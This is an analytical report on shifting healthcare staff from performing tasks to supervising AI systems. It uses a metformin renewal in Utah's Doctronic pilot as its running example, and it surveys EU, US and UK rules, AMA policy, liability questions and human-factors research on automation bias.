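# Moving healthcare staff from doing tasks to supervising AI systems

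## What changes when staff supervise AI systems

Hospitals, clinics and insurers have begun to give AI systems whole tasks that staff used to do, such as interviewing patients, renewing prescriptions, writing notes and processing claims. The staff who did this work now check it, correct it and in most cases answer for it when it goes wrong. Vendors and regulators usually call this human oversight, or keeping a "human in the loop", but the phrase covers very different amounts of control. It can refer to a doctor who reads every order before it is sent or to one who reads one order in twenty at the end of the month.

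A supervisor here is a staff member whom an organisation assigns to check an AI system's work, with the power to correct or stop it. How much of that power they can use in practice depends on their place in the process. Routine prescription renewal is a good example of the differences.

### One renewal, handled four ways

Suppose a patient with type 2 diabetes is running out of metformin. The kidneys clear metformin from the body, so whoever renews the prescription should know how well the patient's kidneys are working. A blood test three months ago showed that their function had worsened, but nobody has acted on the result.

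Ordinarily, a physician handles a prescription request alone. She opens the record, decides whether to approve or refuse the request, and sends any prescription to a pharmacy, where the pharmacist can query it. If she makes a mistake, the line of responsibility is short. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a physician's essay that draws on an article in JAMA Internal Medicine, traces it from the named clinician to her licence, her licensing board and her malpractice insurer.

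She might not find the blood test, though. Oravainen, Airaksinen and colleagues (2021), in *How Physicians Renew Electronic Prescriptions in Primary Care*, shadowed five physicians at a Finnish health centre while they renewed prescriptions, then held focus groups with seven others. The physicians wanted to treat each renewal as a decision about therapy, but many requests and little time turned it into a technical task. They had to piece the patient's history together from separate databases, and the medication list was rarely up to date. Swedish general practitioners described varied habits in *Barriers for general practitioners in post-stroke follow-up within a fragmented healthcare system*: some went through the medication list closely, while others renewed without checking why the patient was taking the drug. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum*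 (2026), a covering clinician in the United States often approves renewals from a queue with only a limited look at recent tests, although national data on this are thin. A fair test of an AI system would compare its renewals with the ones clinicians make under these conditions.

In the second version, software processes the renewal before a physician reviews it. Utah is piloting this with a company called Doctronic. The state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides have signed despite the title, describes the steps. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle. The software matches the name and dose, queries Surescripts (a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records), and works through questions about what the drug is for, whether it still works, and any side effects, other medicines, allergies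 or recent changes in health. For the first 250 patients, a physician licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.

This is approval before release, meaning a person must accept each output before it takes effect. While that rule holds, the physician is in much the same position as someone using a drafting tool, which is software that only proposes text. But Doctronic's system is an AI agent, which is software that carries out several steps of a task itself, such as reading a record and sending an order. If the approval requirement were removed, the system could complete the task without the physician.

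The physician in this version still decides, can stop the renewal by not approving it, and is responsible for what she approves. But the software now reads the patient's answers and a dispensing record before she does, and that record does not reliably include blood tests. She then reads what the software collected, and learns about the patient's kidneys only if she can open the full chart and does so.

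In the third version, the software decides on the renewal and sends it, and a physician reads it afterwards. This is retrospective review, a check on outputs that have already taken effect, and the Utah agreement requires it for the next 1,000 patients. State and federal law do not ordinarily let an AI program handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene, as the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). If a physician notices the kidney result two days later, she can phone the patient, but the prescription has already been sent.

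Escalation, in which the AI system or a member of staff passes a case to someone with more authority or expertise, can still stop it in time. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist, who sees that an AI system issued the renewal, can send it back to a physician. The software also refers cases by rule, for example when information conflicts or a case looks complex. None of these is likely to help the metformin patient. The software's questions cover whether she has had the appropriate blood tests, but she could truthfully answer yes without knowing the result. A JAMA Internal Medicine article quoted in Nonalgorithmic states the general problem: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

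Responsibility is also spread among more parties at this point. The same paper lists five: the developer, a contracted physician who reviewed an earlier batch, the state agency, the pharmacy, and the patient who accepted the terms of service. Utah's licensing division agreed not to enforce certain conduct rules against a provider whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. The agreement leaves patients' legal remedies intact. However, Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company could not be liable for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May 2026 the Utah office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals made under the pilot.

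In the last version, the agreement has physicians review only 5–10% of renewals each month and analyze escalated cases quarterly. No clinician reads the other cases, at least 90% of the total, unless someone escalates them. If the software sends 1,000 renewals in a month and ten are wrong, a random 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten. A 10% sample has about a 65% chance, and the reviewer must then notice the error. Sampling can show a supervisor that the system has gone wrong, and the supervisor can then stop the program. But it does very little for the patient with failing kidneys, whose prescription the supervisor cannot stop.

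This matters more if renewal is a critical process, meaning a task in which an unnoticed error can injure a patient, wrongly deny care or break a legal duty. Doctronic's proposal to the state describes routine renewals as lower-risk encounters. The American College of Physicians (ACP) wrote to Utah's medical licensing board that a refill request may be when someone notices a worsening illness or a complication of the drug, and it objected to any approval without a physician's review at the time. Pharmacy Times' *AI Prescription Refills Spark Debate Over Safety* (2026) also treats renewal as a clinical checkpoint. Utah tried to resolve the issue by excluding controlled substances, injectables and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring from the drug list. But the office's own memorandum proposes requiring current laboratory values for some drugs still on the list, including the anticoagulants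 apixaban and rivaroxaban. The exclusions therefore did not remove the problem, and renewal should count as a critical process.

### Which tasks are moving

Renewals are one item in the longer list below. Prior authorization is the approval an insurer requires before it will pay for a drug or service. Coding means translating the care a patient received into billing codes.

| Task | What the AI system does | What staff still do |
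|---|---|---|
| History taking | Interviews the patient and writes up the answers | Read the summary and ask about gaps |
| Notes | Drafts a note from a recorded visit or the chart | Correct and sign it |
| Patient messages | Drafts replies and explanations of test results | Edit and send them |
| Image reading | Marks or ranks suspicious scans | Confirm or reject the finding |
| Renewals | Proposes or sends the prescription | Approve, review later, take escalated cases |
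| Coding | Suggests billing codes | Check them against the note |
| Claims | Assembles a claim, or assesses one for the insurer | Handle exceptions and disputes |
| Prior authorization | Searches the chart and prepares the request or appeal | Check and submit it; for the insurer, review denials |
| Scheduling | Books and moves appointments | Sort out conflicts |
| Calls | Answers, identifies the caller, logs the request | Take the calls it passes on |

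Epic, a vendor whose record system many American hospitals use, told a conference that more than 85% of its customers actively use its AI, HIT Consultant reported. This is the broadest 2026 figure for how far the change has gone, but it covers tools for clinicians, the back office and patients, and does not show how much work each customer has handed over. A count from a single organisation is easier to interpret. HIT Consultant also reported that an AI agent for calls and appointments at MUSC Health in South Carolina has handled more than 2.2 million calls since 2024 and now also logs refill requests.

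Many AI systems in use do less than their names suggest. Advocate Health runs what HLTH (2026) describes as autonomous agents in its inpatient pharmacies. The pharmacy agent reads a patient's history, medicines and progress notes on its own, but it only writes a summary, which a pharmacist uses to verify the order. Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026) reports that similar summaries have cut chart review at ECU Health in North Carolina by about 20 hours a week. If that is the total for all nine of its hospitals, each saves a little over two hours a week. Memorial Hermann (2026), a Houston health system, uses an Epic tool that drafts explanations of test results for clinicians to edit. Duke's innovation institute, DIHI (2026), reported that a tool in use since November 2025 had written discharge notes on patients' social needs for 13,491 hospitalizations.

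Prior authorization attracts the boldest announcements. *AI Roundup* (Shroff, 2026) lists an "autonomous agent" for it that PrescriberPoint launched in spring 2026, but a launch shows little more than that a product exists. Duke is implementing and evaluating a tool that prepares prior authorization requests and appeals from the chart, according to DIHI. Some of the fastest results involve no AI. *Automating prior authorization without AI* (Myshko, 2026) reports on a Surescripts pilot in which ordinary software matched record data against the payer's criteria and returned approvals in 18 seconds with no human review.

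The label "agentic" doesn't help much in sorting these cases. Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, interviewed 20 developers, implementers and users between August and December 2025 and found no shared definition of the term. They also found that systems sold as autonomous worked under near-total human oversight in practice. Utah's plan to withdraw the physician in stages is unusual compared with those systems.

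### Why a junior colleague is a poor model

In *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026), Basile Njei, a Yale physician who studies AI, says clinicians should look at an agent's work as they would a person's, with a human "orchestrator" in charge of the team. The comparison is natural, and medicine has long experience supervising learners. *Prescription Renewal Request Reviews by Student Pharmacists in a Family Medicine Clinic* (Prudencio and Kim, 2021) describes 35 students who reviewed renewal requests over almost two years. They made 184 recommendations, about five each, and physicians accepted 128. A clinic can handle that much checking. The students also reported learning from the work, which is much of the reason to assign it to them.

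The first change is the volume of work to supervise. In MedCity News' *Healthcare Is Deploying AI Tools*, Sagnik Bhattacharya, who runs the data-integration company Rhapsody, argues that agents work continuously and in parallel, and that organisations can deploy them almost overnight. Rules for access, capacity and security, Bhattacharya adds, still assume human users. Bhattacharya has a commercial interest in this argument, but the description seems right. Supervisors do not read faster when there is more output to check. They also tend to check less carefully after a long run of correct results, which researchers call automation bias.

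AI systems also make different errors from staff. A tired junior doctor might miss one kidney result, but software with no access to kidney results misses them for every patient, and each renewal looks reasonable on its own. Managed Healthcare Executive relays the example of a sepsis-monitoring algorithm that recommends fluids for a patient whose kidney failure makes fluids lethal. Staff can learn to work around a blind spot like that if it stays the same. However, James Hennessy, a life-sciences lawyer whom the magazine interviewed, points out that an agent that regulators approve in January may operate quite differently by July. A junior colleague also changes over six months, but usually improves, and coworkers can see the change.

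Once someone finds an error that an AI system repeats across patients, the developer can fix it for all of them at once, which nobody can do with a hundred separate clinicians. Software can also ask every patient every question, whereas the physicians in Finland ran out of time. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page mentioned anecdotal reports of more thorough history taking, though the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

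Junior doctors know that they can lose their licence if they are careless. No such penalty applies to software, so the pressure to be careful must fall on the company or the supervisor. Utah eased that pressure on one company, Doctronic, by agreeing not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against the firm as long as it keeps to its contract, as *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains. The state can still end the agreement at any time, which is a kind of sanction, and injured patients can still sue. Physicians elsewhere have no such relief. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe a "double bind" in American malpractice law, under which a physician bears the blame for following a harmful AI recommendation and also for ignoring a helpful one.

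### What each kind of evidence can show

Legal texts establish who must check an AI system's output and who is responsible for the result, but they don't show whether a person with forty charts waiting can do the checking. The oldest source of evidence on that is human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, which offers well-tested expectations about where supervision fails. Most of this research concerns cockpits, control rooms and simpler medical devices, so applying it to a system that writes fluent clinical prose is partly a guess.

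Controlled experiments come closest to answering the central question of whether clinicians catch errors, because the researchers plant the errors and know how many there are. But these experiments are less realistic than everyday practice. Participants know they are being studied, and planted errors are usually far more frequent than real ones.

Reports from deployed systems cover real patients, but their measures need a close look. One of Utah's benchmarks is concordance, the rate at which physician and software agree. Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, especially when one reads only what the other collected. By this measure, the metformin renewal would probably count as a success. Investigations by regulators, courts and journalists can expose such a case in detail, but they can't establish how common it is. System records, including the audit trails that log an agent's steps,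 can show whether the supervisor opened the chart and for how long, but not how she interpreted it.

Studies of skill test whether people can still do a task after handing it over. This takes time and requires a comparison group, which many studies lack. Staff accounts describe workload and pressure that logs don't record, but they usually come from small groups. For example, the twelve physicians in Oravainen's study all worked for one municipality.

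There is still little evidence on AI agents in particular. A November review, Ardic (2026), found mostly technical validation, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks, with relatively little prospective testing in routine care. Much of what we can say about supervising agents therefore has to come from people who supervised simpler tools.

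## What laws and professional rules ask of the supervisor

Lawmakers and professional bodies have written rules on human oversight before better evidence about agents is available. Most of these rules apply to someone other than the supervisor. European law places duties on the company that builds an AI system and the organisation that uses it, while American device law applies to the manufacturer. The supervising clinician answers mainly to professional standards and negligence law, which are both much older than AI.

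### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, reserves its main oversight duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 concerns design. The developer must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and malfunctions
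- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or halt it with a stop button or something similar.

For the metformin renewal, Article 14 would give the physician grounds to insist that the software clearly state that it cannot see blood tests. It would not specify when she has to read the renewal, because the oversight measures vary with the system's risk, autonomy and context, and do not always include approval before release. Reversing an output also has limits in medicine, because cancelling a prescription does not undo the effects of tablets the patient has already taken.

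Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system. A hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a risk, and keep its logs. This is the closest the Act comes to regulating the supervisor's working conditions, but it sets no numerical limits on workload. If a hospital gave one nurse 300 AI drafts to check in a shift, an inspector could argue that the nurse lacked support, but could not cite a legal maximum. The European Commission has to write guidelines on applying both articles, and these could be more specific.

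Article 4, on AI literacy, is broader and weaker. It applies to developers and users of any AI system, high-risk or not. Originally they had to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this with a duty to take measures that "support the development" of literacy, and added that they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The stated reason was the burden on smaller companies. A hospital that offers a sensible course has probably complied, even if some staff still can't recognise a bad output after taking it.

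The same amendment postponed the other two articles. These dates have applied since it entered into force on 27 July 2026:

| Duty | Systems covered | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | All AI systems | 2 February 2025, with the weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk AI in products listed in Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

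Annex III includes emergency patient triage, public authorities' decisions on who is eligible for healthcare services, and the pricing of health insurance. Medical software comes under the later date if it is a device that needs an outside conformity assessment. A tool that only drafts notes or books appointments often fits neither category, and then Articles 14 and 26 do not apply to it.

The duties will apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly after that date. Further units of the same model are treated the same way. A private hospital could therefore install a diagnostic system in 2027 and still be using it in 2030 without either article applying to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

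The amendment also lets the Commission limit some duties for AI in medical devices and similar products where existing product law gives equivalent protection. The Commission must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. It can limit Article 14 but not Article 26, so a developer might be excused some of the Act's design requirements while the hospital would still have to find competent people and support them. As of December 2026, Article 4 is the only one of the three that a European supervisor can invoke.

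### The American exemption for reviewable advice

American device law deals with supervision indirectly, through an exemption. In 2016 Congress took certain decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device, and so out of the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) oversight as a device. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
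2. It works with medical information, such as a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations about it.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency reads these criteria. For independent review, it recommends that the developer describe in plain language what the software is for, what inputs it needs, how it works and how well it performed in validation. The output should also flag missing, corrupted or unexpected data to the professional. A renewal tool built this way would show the physician that it had no recent kidney result, which would help her more than a fluent summary that left the test out.

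Software that flags low potassium when a physician prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, can qualify for the exemption. Software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events gives a single answer rather than a list of options, so it is not exempt, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements for it. If the software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA actively oversees it as a device. The FDA reasons that a professional facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice, and that automation bias increases under time pressure. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 text largely moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth, where the FDA now weighs it together with the level of automation.

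This reasoning also applies to non-urgent decisions made in large numbers. A physician with forty routine renewals to clear before lunch may have no more time for each than an emergency doctor has for a warning. The FDA's guidance addresses the urgency of a decision but sets no limit on the length of the queue. The fourth criterion also depends on what the developer intends the software to make possible, so a product can meet it even if most of the physicians who use it approve everything unread.

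Software that acts without waiting for approval fits the exemption poorly. The third criterion covers software that informs a professional's judgment, and the FDA excludes software meant to replace or direct that judgment. The fourth makes sense only if someone can still decline the recommendation. A physician who reads a renewal two days after the software sent it is reviewing an action rather than a recommendation, so software that decides on renewals and sends them seems to be a device. The same software might keep the exemption if it only proposed renewals to a physician and showed her the basis for each. Whether a physician approves renewals before they are sent therefore affects the developer's legal position as well as the patient's care. Even if the software is a device, the FDA may not enforce the requirements. It signaled that it would not intervene in Utah's pilot.

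Some states regulate the review itself. Texas's Senate Bill 1188, passed in 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations drawn from a patient's record, if they review all records created with AI to the standards of the Texas Medical Board. They must also tell patients that they use AI. California's Assembly Bill 3030, passed in 2024, requires clinics that send patients clinical information written by generative AI to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. Review is therefore a duty in Texas but a way to avoid the disclaimer in California. A California provider who only skims a message could technically meet the exemption while removing a warning that might have made the patient more careful.

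### British professional regulation

In the United Kingdom, ten statutory bodies regulate health professionals and, in England, social workers. The Professional Standards Authority (PSA) oversees these bodies. In February 2026 it held a workshop on how to guide professionals who use AI, and Smith, Ives and colleagues (2026) wrote up the workshop in *Artificial Intelligence*. The 38 participants were mostly regulators and people who use health services. Professionals who use AI were not represented because they had a separate event, so we can learn little from the findings about how staff check AI on a ward. The findings are also suggestions for further work and do not bind anyone.

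Participants broadly thought that regulators should help professionals apply their existing standards to AI and had little need to invent new ones. One group compared AI notes with dictation. Doctors have long had someone else type up their recordings, and the doctor who signed the letter was always responsible for its accuracy. The comparison is fair about responsibility, but AI notes take more work to check. A typist reproduces what the doctor said, while an AI system that summarises a consultation leaves parts of it out, and the doctor has to remember the conversation to notice what is missing.

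Workshop participants worried that employers would push staff to use AI for efficiency without giving them time to check it. One group suggested that professional guidance could help even if it added no new duty, because a clinician could show it to an employer and insist on time for the checks. Participants also thought individual users should not have to detect faults before a system goes into service, and one considered it unfair to expect users to allow for drift, a model's loss of accuracy as real-world conditions diverge from its training data.

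They could not agree on who should be responsible for harm. Depending on the scenario, they named the professional, the hospital or dental practice, or the developer, and many thought responsibility would have to be decided case by case. They wanted regulators to clarify this but produced no method for doing so.

A larger inquiry, which gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, reported in September. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, had set it up as an independent commission. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026) contains proposals that await a government response. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes the main proposal as a learner's plate for new models. A model would start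 under close supervision and tight limits, and would gain fuller authorisation once it had proved safe in real use. The Commission also wants devices to be monitored continuously after that.

The Commission's proposals on responsibility matter more for the supervisor. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the Commission wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to record which risk controls each side has promised. Otherwise, the Commission warns, frontline staff could be "left carrying the full weight" of what happens after deployment. With such a record, if the hospital had promised protected time for checking and the manufacturer had promised to display missing data, an investigator could ask whether each had kept its promise before turning to the clinician who approved the output.

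HTN also reports current MHRA guidance on software that listens to consultations. Under British rules, some products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes "for a clinician to review" are not medical devices. As with the American exemption, these products fall outside device regulation partly because a clinician is expected to review their output. The MHRA tells users to consider carefully what information and practices they need to use such products safely, which leaves much of that work to hospitals and clinics.

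### The American Medical Association and the case for licensing AI

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of physicians in the United States, has taken the clearest position against autonomous systems. In June 2026 it adopted policies under which AI should be an assistive tool and never an autonomous decision-maker. It opposes replacing physician review with AI in insurers' coverage decisions, and wants insurers' review tools audited every year and after any significant change to the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines. Awesome Capital's *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026) quotes a resolution under which the AMA will lobby for laws requiring AI tools to be used "at the direction of the treating physician".

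Standing AMA policy is more exact about who can supervise. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a resolution proposed to the AMA's section for private-practice physicians, reprints the policy. It calls for a "qualified human" at specified points in any clinical decision that AI influences, and defines this as a licensed physician qualified and trained to provide the same service without AI. Under the policy, the greater the potential harm, the earlier the physician should step in. AI also should not create records on a physician's behalf without that physician's consent and final review.

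The definition usefully tests for ability, which a job title does not guarantee. Read strictly, however, it excludes the pharmacists and nurses who already check a good deal of AI output and may be better at checking some of it. It also assumes that physicians will remain able to do the task unaided. *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, a framework the AMA published in August 2026, makes it a professional duty for physicians to preserve the independent expertise that oversight requires. The framework accepts that some of physicians' current work will move to technology and other staff, but lists clinical judgment and accountability among the responsibilities that stay with physicians.

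By October the AMA's language had become more conditional. Bruce (2026), in the Becker's Hospital Review article *AMA*, reports a governance framework for agentic AI that requires evidence before such systems are given clinical authority, and includes four questions to guide liability and licensure. The June resolution had already required the AMA to study the licensing of autonomous and semiautonomous AI. Tyroch's firmer proposal was for model legislation that would stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers" and declare that AI will not substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care.

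Tyroch was responding to proposals that include the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in the House of Representatives that would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. The Cicero Institute, a policy organisation in Texas, has also written model legislation for an autonomous AI provider. Utah has gone further in practice by waiving rules for one company, but it did not create a licence.

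The case for licensing is stronger than the AMA's June position suggests. If a physician must read every output, the system saves only part of the physician's time, and patients who wait weeks for an appointment gain little. Human practice is also a low standard for comparison in some tasks, as the rushed renewals in Finland and Sweden showed. A licence could also improve accountability, because the state could require the licensed company to carry insurance, report errors and accept inspection, and could stop the system's use for every patient at once by suspending the licence. The AMA already supports part of this, since its policy is that developers of autonomous clinical systems should accept liability for failures and insure themselves.

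A medical licence is a strange template for regulating software, though. It certifies a person whose training the board can examine and whose abilities change slowly. A company can replace an AI model overnight, so the licensed version may no longer exist when a complaint arrives. The British learner's plate avoids some of this by authorising a product in stages and continuing to monitor it. The AMA represents physicians, who would lose work and income if AI systems could practise alone, so it has as clear an interest in the outcome as any vendor, though its arguments may still be right. The October wording is easier to defend than the blanket opposition, provided that someone defines the required evidence in advance and a system can fail the test.

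### Does a named person make a process safe?

The AI Act, the FDA's exemption, the Texas law and the AMA's policies all rely on a person to notice the AI's mistakes. Several acknowledge that this is difficult. The FDA describes automation bias as either following bad advice or failing to act because no prompt appeared. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of this bias, although awareness may not be enough to resist it.

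Smith and colleagues report that workshop participants saw a problem with error reporting: someone has to know that an error happened, and putting a trained person in charge does not guarantee that. Supervisors need some source of information or judgment that doesn't come from the system, though one participant went too far in thinking that people must be better than the AI to judge whether it is correct. A physician who would never match the software at recalling drug interactions can still see that it has the wrong patient. *Beyond Automation*, a conceptual paper by Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026), similarly argues that meaningful oversight needs competence and independence, which the formal presence of a human does not supply.

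A named supervisor can make a process less safe if others become less careful because they rely on her. Suppose software gets 10 of every 1,000 renewals wrong, and a physician who reads them all notices half of the errors. Five errors then reach patients instead of ten. But if the developer counts on her review and tests the software less, and errors rise to 30, 15 will reach patients even if she still notices half. That is more than the ten that reached them with better-tested software and no reviewer. These numbers are invented, but the incentive to test less exists wherever a regulator lightens a product's obligations because a clinician will review the output.

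The public nonetheless wants human oversight. The Health Foundation, a British charity, held workshops on AI regulation with 78 members of the public for the Commission, and the MHRA lists the principles that came out of them. Accuracy was the participants' top priority, and human oversight was a critical condition for using AI at all. They may value oversight for reasons other than catching errors, such as having somebody to question, and their support for it doesn't show that it makes care more accurate.

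Naming a supervisor is therefore a reasonable start, but it proves very little about safety. An organisation that wants to claim more about safety should be able to show that the supervisor sees information the system lacks, has time to use it, and can stop an output without permission. It should also know what share of the system's errors the supervisor catches, which it can find out only by checking some of the outputs the supervisor approved.

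### Liability without control

Smith and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

Supervisors in healthcare could easily end up in this position. In the metformin case, the developer chose which data the software reads, and the clinic decided how many renewals the physician would check in an hour. She controlled only the final approval, which carries her name. A hospital's lawyer could truthfully argue that she had the power to refuse. The same argument would apply to every error she missed, however many renewals the clinic gave her, so the clinic would have little reason to give her fewer.

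The reply is that accountability needs a person. A patient who has been harmed wants someone who can explain the decision and face consequences for it, and software can do neither. Spreading responsibility can make that person harder to find, because the parties can blame one another, as at least five could in Utah's arrangement. Some workshop participants firmly held that professionals bear ultimate responsibility for how they use AI. Patient Safety Learning reports that, in the evidence the Commission collected, healthcare professionals wanted to maintain clinical accountability, even though respondents strongly agreed that it should not rest with a single person or institution.

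Some person must answer for each decision, but that person need not be the last one to touch it. It could be the medical director who signs off the checking workload or the executive who approves the software for release. The workshop also separated responsibility from blame: a professional can be responsible for an error that system pressures made likely without deserving a sanction. AMA policy puts liability on whoever is best placed to know the risks and prevent the harm, and on whoever mandates a system if the mandate keeps others from reducing the risk. It would also protect physicians who had no reason to know of a problem. The policy suits physicians, but it is sound. Supervisors should answer for errors that they had the information, time and authority to stop, and the organisation should answer for withholding any of the three.

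Malpractice law partly defines what a supervisor must do. In both the United States and England, clinicians owe patients reasonable care, and using software does not remove that duty. Courts compare what the clinician did with what competent professionals would have done. A physician who signs a note without reading it will struggle to defend herself by blaming the program that wrote it. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence, so the hospital or its insurer often pays, although the clinician may still face a licensing board. Patients cannot sue the AI system. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group chaired by the Master of the Rolls, has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has published guidance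 on how its indemnity schemes might treat AI.

What counts as reasonable supervision is much less settled. Courts have decided few cases in which a clinician relied on modern AI, so it is hard to predict whether a jury would excuse a physician who followed a well-tested system that turned out to be wrong. Ignoring such a system is also risky, which is the other half of the double bind Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe. Tambone and colleagues propose the term "professional exigibility" for the point at which a validated AI tool is so established and accessible that a patient could reasonably expect a doctor to consider it. They leave each jurisdiction to decide when a tool has reached that point.

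It is also unsettled how clinicians, hospitals and developers should share liability. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, which affects whether an injured patient must prove that the developer was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product if it reaches the market after 9 December 2026. Contracts can shift the cost among the companies involved, but a clinician who never saw the contract may not know how much of it falls on her.

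Retrospective review raises a question that older cases barely address. A physician who samples 5% of an agent's renewals never opens the other 95% of the charts. It is unclear whether she owes those patients any duty, or whether her only duty is to notice from the sample that the system is failing and stop it.

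## Human-factors theory and earlier automation in medicine

A physician who has the time, information and authority to stop a wrong prescription renewal can still let it through, because checking a machine that is usually right is difficult. Psychologists identified most of the reasons in industrial plants and cockpits, decades before software was used to renew prescriptions. Medicine has also moved staff from hands-on work to supervision before, in laboratories, cervical screening and anaesthesia.

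### What automation leaves for people

The classic account, *Ironies of Automation*, concerns the control rooms of process plants. Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers see the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator with the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, often the hardest ones. In a clinic, the AI agent would take the patients on a stable dose with recent tests, and the physician would get those with conflicting records or unusual doses. These cases take longer, so a clinic that expects her to handle as many per hour as before will give her too little time.

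Staff who supervise an automated system get less practice at the task it performs. Bainbridge pointed out that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they build it by acting and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching without practice doesn't replace this experience. The operators who supervised the first automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge worried that later generations would lack those skills. Studies of deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, now test whether the same problem occurs in medicine.

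Operators also lose track of what is going on, which researchers call a loss of situation awareness. Bainbridge reports that manual operators sometimes came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly takes over from a machine doesn't have that time. A physician who has handled a patient's last four renewals may remember that her kidney results were getting worse, but a supervisor who opens an escalated case has no such memory to draw on. Unlike a plant operator, though, the supervisor can usually read the chart first, because the renewal can wait.

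If a computer makes decisions faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person can't verify them as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". That conclusion is too strong for prescription renewals if the physician has information that the software lacks, such as a kidney test result, but it applies almost unchanged if she sees only the software's summary.

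Two other observations from the same paper apply to current AI systems. Automatic controls can mask a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. When an AI summary doesn't mention that a blood test is missing, its fluency makes the omission hard to notice. Plants also tried to keep operators attentive by making them write a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Healthcare staff can likewise click "approve" without noticing what they are approving.

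*The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises human-factors engineering for treating variation in how people work as a liability, even though few of the field's own solutions would work without that variation. A physician who departs from the checklist because a patient's answers seem strange may catch an error that no item on the list covers. Bainbridge made the related point that it is ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence.

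### Why people miss rare errors

Bainbridge cited experiments from 1950 which found that even highly motivated people stop watching a display effectively after about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Many discussions of human oversight rely on that result, but it transfers poorly to reviewing documents. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that participants in vigilance experiments look for signals that appear briefly and vanish, whereas a screening image stays in view until the reader moves on. A renewal request also stays in view until the reviewer moves on.

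Research on searching for rare targets is a better match. In these experiments, people look for an object in a series of images, and the researchers vary how often it appears. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition in which 1–30% of images contained the target and one in which 40–60% did. Earlier studies had shown that making targets rarer can by itself raise the share people miss from 10% to 30–40%.

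Such a rise might occur because people become worse at telling a target from its surroundings, or because they demand more evidence before they report one. Caruso and colleagues found a large shift in the evidence people demanded, about 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), but no reliable change in their ability to tell targets from their surroundings. A reviewer who misses a wrong dose may therefore be able to recognise it, and a course on recognising wrong doses may not help her much.

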